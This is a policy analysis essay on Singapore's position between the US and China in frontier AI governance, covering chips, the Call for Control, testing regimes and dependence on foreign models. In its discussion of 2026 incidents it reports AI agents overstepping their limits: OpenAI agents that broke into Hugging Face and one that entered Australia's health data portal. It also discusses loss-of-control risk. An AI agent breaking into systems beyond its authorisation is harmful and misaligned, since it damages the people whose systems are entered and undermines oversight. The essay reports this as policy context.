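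The theory is weakest on chips. Tran counts the large data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run in Singapore among the foundations of Singapore's power, because the region's data passes through them. But American companies own these data centres, their most advanced chips come under American export law, and under the November rule Washington can now limit which customers they serve. Tran expected Singapore's flexible, software-based strengths to protect it from being trapped in this way. Those strengths help with standards but not with chips, because software needs hardware to run on.

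The chip dispute also casts some doubt on her claim about auditing. The United States sent its own inspectors and later imposed a licence requirement. If rivals relied on Singapore's credibility, the United States might instead have accepted Singapore's word about where the chips went. None of the agreements in the table obliges either power to accept a Singaporean audit of the other's models.

Helberg's invitation could change this. If Singapore designed an audit that showed which customers were using a data centre's chips without exposing their work, American officials might accept it in place of some of their own checks, and other countries on the list might copy it. Singapore would then have real influence through auditing, much as Tran describes. But the audit would exist to enforce an American policy against China, so Beijing could hardly regard the auditor as neutral.

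Dependence on chips therefore limits some of Singapore's choices much more than others. It gives the United States a say in which Chinese customers Singapore's data centres can serve, and it makes joining WAICO riskier. It has not stopped Singapore from comparing standards with China or inviting Chinese researchers. If Singapore decides not to join WAICO, outsiders will struggle to tell whether American pressure was the reason, because Singapore may also doubt that the organisation will matter. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* makes a similar point about ASEAN, whose members seem to base their decisions more on their own needs and partnerships than on a regional split between two camps.

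### Does the Call for Control fit?

In September 2026 Singapore signed the Call for Control of frontier AI, which neither the United States nor China joined. This loosely fits selective alignment, because the Call is a statement on one subject and signing it did not require Singapore to give up any other partner.

The signature fits the idea of a broker much less well. A broker gains influence by carrying proposals between two sides that each might accept. Here Singapore joined other countries in making demands that would mainly affect American and Chinese companies. It acted as a customer worried about what it buys, and as a small state that wants rules to bind the powerful. Balakrishnan's speech on international law explains the signature better than Tran's theory does.

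A wider problem with the theory is that almost any choice can count as selective alignment, whether Singapore joins an American group, a Chinese group, both or neither. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted what Singapore would refuse. One reasonable prediction is that Singapore will decline any agreement that forbids it to work with the United States or China. A formal American demand to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO would test this prediction.

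### What does China want from AI?

The day before his UN speech, Balakrishnan discussed China's motives with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society. He said that China sees AI through its history. After missing the Industrial Revolution, it suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and it is determined not to miss the next great change. In his account, China cares about more than finishing ahead of the United States. It also wants a level playing field and access to technology, and it resents anyone who stands in its way.

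Rudd pointed to China's heavy state subsidies. Balakrishnan agreed that China uses them widely but thought they explained only part of its success. He also mentioned China's strength in science and manufacturing, and the fierce domestic competition that has produced cheap, efficient models. He thought the American advantage was the ability to turn technology quickly into products and profitable companies.

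Balakrishnan said he was guessing at what Chinese leaders think. His account is sympathetic, comes from a minister whose country wants good relations with Beijing, and leaves out military aims. If he is right, Chinese leaders would see a request to slow down AI development, or a new limit on chips, as another attempt to hold their country back. They might find it easier to accept safety measures such as shared tests or warnings about accidents, which do not require China to stay behind.

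Tan Kiat How made the practical case for such measures on 24 September at a forum in Singapore on business with China. He said countries need "communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense", so that they can learn from serious failures. On a panel there, Zhang Hongjiang of Tsinghua University said the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that they needed to communicate as their nuclear arsenals grew. He added that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it is not a physical object, The Straits Times reported.

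### Does hosting rivals change what they do?

Singapore has helped keep channels open between the United States and China mostly by providing a place to meet. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described the country as a "neutral hub" that had kept AI safety under discussion through technical work behind the scenes. American and Chinese researchers worked on both editions of the Singapore Consensus in Singapore.

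A sceptic would say the researchers might have met anyway, because they write papers together and attend the same conferences in other countries. People who travel to a safety conference already care about safety, and they return to employers who are still competing with one another. The American and Chinese governments also need a host less if they talk directly, and Balakrishnan mentioned in his UN speech early efforts by the two countries to begin a dialogue on AI.

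Some evidence suggests that hosting does more than this, but it is inconclusive. Chinese companies and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology first contributed to the Consensus in 2026, and the Academy finished its mapping with IMDA later that year. Meetings in Singapore may have made this work easier. But the Singaporean and Chinese governments had agreed in 2024 to study each other's frameworks, so the mapping might have happened without the conference.

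None of this is evidence that a developer has changed how it tests or releases models because of something it learned in Singapore. Such a change would be hard to detect, since companies rarely explain where they got an idea.

An emergency would be a harder test of the venue's value. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a hospital network in the other, officials would need to reach each other within hours, which an annual conference cannot provide. They would need named contacts available at any hour, an agreed way to confirm that a message is genuine, and permission to share technical details with a rival. Singapore could offer to maintain the contact list and run practice exercises for governments and companies. Both powers would have to trust Singapore with information about their failures, which takes much more trust than letting their researchers attend a conference.

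## How far does Singapore agree with the Western-led view of frontier AI risk?

Singapore's ministers have accepted the central claim of the Western-led frontier safety agenda, that frontier AI may cause severe harm and needs government-backed testing. They have not joined the calls for slower development or made testing compulsory at home. They also worry about depending on a few foreign companies.

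### How Western is the agenda?

Western governments did the most to make frontier AI risk a subject for diplomacy. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up what is now its AI Security Institute the same month. But governments outside the West also accepted the basic claim from the start. China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

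Singapore accepts the few points about frontier AI risk on which governments broadly agree: severe harm is possible, somebody other than the developer should test the models, and officials need enough technical skill to understand the results. People sometimes call this agreement a Western-led consensus.

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, supports these claims but does not settle how great the danger is. It said that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision. According to Digital Watch, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, acknowledged deep uncertainty at the New Delhi summit and pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper chamber, also considers both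 the likelihood of loss of control and the harm it would do uncertain.

Some researchers go much further. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill humanity by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent, The Straits Times reported. That is one person's estimate, and the International AI Safety Report gives no such figure.

Western governments disagree about most of the questions a law would have to settle. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Britain relies on developers' consent to test their models. Its technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Security Institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Six months later, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*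 that Britain wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

Americans are divided over frontier AI safety. President Trump rejected a slowdown because it might let China overtake the United States, and he has overseen a voluntary safety pact among technology executives. The chief sponsors of three state laws on frontier safety take a harder line, calling the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Brussels, London and Washington also differ on compulsory testing, so Singapore has no single Western position to copy.

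### Singapore's position, claim by claim

| Question | Western positions | Singapore's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Could people lose control of AI? | Scientists think it possible but disagree about the likelihood; the head of Britain's MI5 has named it as a potential future risk | Possible, and a reason to limit what AI agents may do |
| Could AI help someone cause a catastrophe? | Widely accepted, with biological weapons and cyberattacks as the usual examples | Accepted, though most of its practical work is on cyberattacks |
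| Should developers slow down? | Several executives say yes and the US president says no; the Call for Control does not ask for it | Too late for a halt; no support for a slower pace |
| Should testing before release be compulsory? | The EU requires evaluations; Britain relies on agreement with developers | Yes in the Call for Control, but no such duty in Singapore |
| Should governments have access to the models? | Britain tests some models before release, by agreement | Yes where appropriate, by agreement |
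| Who should make the rules? | The EU legislates for its own market; several European leaders also want to explore a UN institution | Every state should have a say, possibly through a UN convention |

Teo relies less on the leading developers to prevent misuse than the Western-led agenda usually does. In a Facebook post on 2 October 2026, she called their safeguards "important, but insufficient", according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. She reasons that criminals can turn to open-weights models instead, so she wants potential victims to repair flaws faster, detect attacks earlier and recover sooner.

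This argument is sound for cyberattacks, because even perfect tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not protect a hospital from an attacker who uses a modified open-weights model. It doesn't apply to biological weapons, which Foreign Minister Balakrishnan also listed among the dangers in his UN speech. Better cybersecurity doesn't protect people from a pathogen, so limits on what the models can do matter more, and Singapore depends on others to set and test those limits.

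The clearest difference is over the pace of development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a slower pace. Balakrishnan told the UN that it was too late for a halt, which would be more drastic than Amodei's proposal, but he also argued against the idea behind a slowdown. "Rules do not stop us or slow us down," he said, according to The Straits Times. In his view, they give people the confidence to move faster.

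Singapore has accepted part of the case for slowing down. In her September post about aviation, Teo wrote that safeguards for advanced AI need more research and testing, and that "this takes time". If capabilities keep advancing in the meantime, safeguards will fall further behind. Ministers have not drawn this conclusion, probably for diplomatic reasons. China's foreign ministry had answered Amodei with a warning against "fear-mongering", so a Singaporean call for a slowdown would have annoyed both China and the United States without changing their plans.

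Singapore's policy on access to models resembles Britain's, but Singapore gets less access. Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a British statement quoted in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026). Under Singapore's June agreement with Microsoft, the two will only explore ways to test frontier models, including how safely the models operate across different languages, as Lee reported.

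Singapore differs more from its Western partners on who should make the rules. The Western-led agenda grew through invitation-only summits and a network of ten members, most of them rich. Balakrishnan wants every state to have a stake in any lasting arrangement. Yet Singapore has gained a good deal from the smaller format, since it helped lead all three of the network's published tests.

### Neither dismissing extinction nor assuming it

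Teo gave the government's fullest answer on the worst risks in a written reply to Parliament on 6 October 2026. She said the government does not dismiss "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks from AI or assume that they will happen. According to CNA, the government's approach is to watch the evidence closely, build the technical skills to understand advanced AI, and work with other countries on severe risks as the evidence develops. She added that the National AI Council gives strategic direction on AI risks, a broader role than the mainly economic tasks it received in February.

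The next day, Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, urged companies not to let doomsday narratives paralyse them, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. The two statements are compatible, because a food distributor can stop its staff from pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot even though it can do nothing about extinction.

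Teo's answer is close to the scientific position because it reflects the uncertainty in the International AI Safety Report. It also commits the government to very little. A minister who put the risk at one in a thousand could give the same answer as one who put it at one in ten, although the second would have reason to spend far more on prevention.

Waiting for evidence is also risky, because the most convincing evidence of loss of control might be an event that nobody can reverse. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt ineffective measures if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait.

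One solution is to decide in advance which test results would require action. Tan came close to proposing this in September, when he said countries should agree on when to add safeguards after a system crosses an important capability threshold. The Straits Times reported that these safeguards included restricting access to dangerous capabilities and limiting which systems a model can reach. He did not suggest where any threshold should be.

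### What if a foreign government cuts off access?

Frontier safety research mostly concerns what a model might do, but Singapore also has to consider losing access to one. Speaking to safety researchers in May 2026, Teo named over-dependence as one of four concerns, after trust, cybersecurity and jobs. She warned that policymakers may have little idea how anyone decided who could use a system.

After a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, MP Kenneth Tiong asked in Parliament how the government would secure access to frontier AI. MDDI (2026) replied that frontier models help with specific tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that such tasks make up a small share of demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and planned to spread the risk by working with several providers.

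The ministry is probably right that most offices can manage with an older model. Cybersecurity is the important exception, because a bank using an older model may face an attacker using a newer one. Working with several providers protects a bank more against a company's decision than a government's. If Anthropic left the market, the bank could switch to OpenAI or Google, but a single American order could cover all three. Open-weights models that the bank has already downloaded are a better precaution, since nobody can withdraw them. But Teo considers their safeguards the easiest to bypass, so Singapore may have to give up some safety for independence.

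Britain, a close American ally, has the same problem. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the chair said the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. A witness argued that Britain should build bargaining power in parts of the AI supply chain instead of trying to produce everything at home.

Teo also rejects self-sufficiency in AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, she said that confining AI to a country's own shores gives "a false sense of security". She thought this was unachievable and feared that countries that tried would lose access to the most sophisticated applications and fall further behind. She preferred Bengio's goal of a world in which every country is "at the table, not on the menu". According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, she said in New York that September that most countries cannot develop frontier models and do not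 need to, but should get help adopting AI.

This is a strong argument against complete isolation, which few governments propose, but a weaker one against partial independence. Singapore itself pays for some independence by funding SEA-LION, its language model for the region, and expanding its national research computing. One of its existing supercomputers has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the government's *NAIS update*, the strategy revision of May 2026. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but local researchers could keep using them if a foreign cloud service stopped.

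### Mandatory testing abroad, voluntary cooperation at home

By signing the Call for Control, Wong asked developers to accept mandatory testing that his own government does not require. Singapore can reasonably defend this difference because the Call covers what developers do before they release a frontier model, and no company in Singapore makes one. Singapore's own frameworks are mostly for the banks, shops and ministries that use AI. Countries also gain bargaining power by acting together. If developers' home countries tested each model properly, other countries would not have to repeat the work. Similarly, in aviation, the authority in the manufacturer's country certifies an aircraft's design, and other countries build on its findings.

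But countries that import aircraft can refuse an uncertified plane, whereas Singapore has set no such condition for AI models, even in essential services. The reply also depends on the developers' home governments making testing compulsory, but the American and Chinese governments did not even sign the Call.

The government also replies that voluntary rules are a trial. It says in its strategy update that it has found voluntary frameworks useful for testing its assumptions first. It is also assessing whether Singapore needs a general law on AI. MDDI has explained that sector-specific guidelines may not be compulsory at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy.

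Nobody has said what would end the trial. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, asked what would turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor, consult and adjust, but it did not say what would prompt such standards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the voluntary rules are a trial or a settled preference.

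### Why does Singapore take this position?

Small states benefit from common rules, which explains much of Singapore's diplomacy. This fits Singapore's signing of the Call, its interest in a UN convention and its insistence that every country should have a say. It does not explain why Singapore has been slow to impose binding rules on companies at home, where it doesn't need other countries to agree.

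Commercial interest explains that better. In September Tan said Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value. He compared this with its rise as a financial centre, which came from companies' confidence in operating there rather than from a large home market. He also said knowing who authorised an AI agent's purchase, and who answers for mistakes, was becoming a requirement for commerce. On this view, Singapore should have enough safety to win customers' trust but avoid duties that might drive developers away.

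Signing a demand for mandatory testing probably lost Singapore little goodwill among the companies it is courting, even though they would have to comply. CNA noted that Amodei had already suggested giving independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The signature therefore may not contradict the commercial explanation, although it seems to.

The incidents of 2026 are a third possible influence on ministers' views, though the record suggests that they affected the timing more than the underlying concern. IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* in 2025 that the Singapore Consensus responded to growing concern about AI outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern it. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* that October, Teo (2025) asked how to manage a "potential loss of human control", nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents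 had broken into Hugging Face.

The ministry's answers to Parliament were more cautious. In February 2026 a member asked how rogue "sentient" AI might damage defence, finance and transport. MDDI (2026) replied that there was no evidence of sentience, that it had not studied the matter, and that it was focusing on practical safeguards such as access restrictions and monitoring. In another reply, MDDI described many of the risks from AI agents as extensions of existing challenges.

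The OpenAI break-in did not immediately change this. When a member asked about it in August, MDDI (2026) referred her to an answer from May. The bigger change came in late September, after Amodei's warning and after Australia discovered that an OpenAI agent had entered its health data portal. By then Finland and Norway had also given Singapore a document to sign. The comparison is rough, because the members asked different questions and a question about sentience is likely to get a dismissive answer.

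These motives are hard to separate while the same policies serve both safety and business. They would be easier to separate if a leading developer threatened to withhold a model because of a proposed Singaporean law on reporting incidents. The government would probably drop the law if it cared most about investment, but would have reason to pass it anyway if it cared most about common rules or the evidence.

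### Too Western, or too cautious?

Some critics object to the frontier agenda itself. Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI governance and often overlook the priorities of poorer countries. They describe the African Union's 2024 strategy, which has four categories of risk, none of them centred on loss of control. The categories are environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water; bias and breaches of data protection; unemployment and unequal access to AI; and threats to African values, including the loss of native knowledge.

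This objection is more to the agenda's priorities than to its evidence, since an escaped agent could disrupt a hospital in Lagos as easily as one in London. But a government with few specialists has to choose what they study. Teo's list of concerns from May partly resembles the African one. It began with scams and false content and included jobs, while loss of control came up only as part of cybersecurity.

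cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a German-language report on the Call for Control, includes a different objection from Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch. He argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than the technology. A global agreement would take years, he says, while the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws now and threaten executives with prison. This approach suits large markets better than Singapore, which would struggle to prosecute an executive in California.

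Others want Singapore and its partners to move faster. An opinion article carried by Singapore Law Watch argues that the world should build institutions to prevent a catastrophe before one happens. It also warns that many states will import rules they had no say in writing. Singapore has largely avoided this, but it has used its influence mainly to shape research priorities, tests and guidance.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who contributed to the Singapore Consensus, hopes governments will go further. Davies reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Tegmark wants them to treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs must pass trials before companies can sell them. MDDI has justified waiting by saying that testing standards are still developing, but Singapore is helping to write those standards, so this reason will weaken as that work succeeds.
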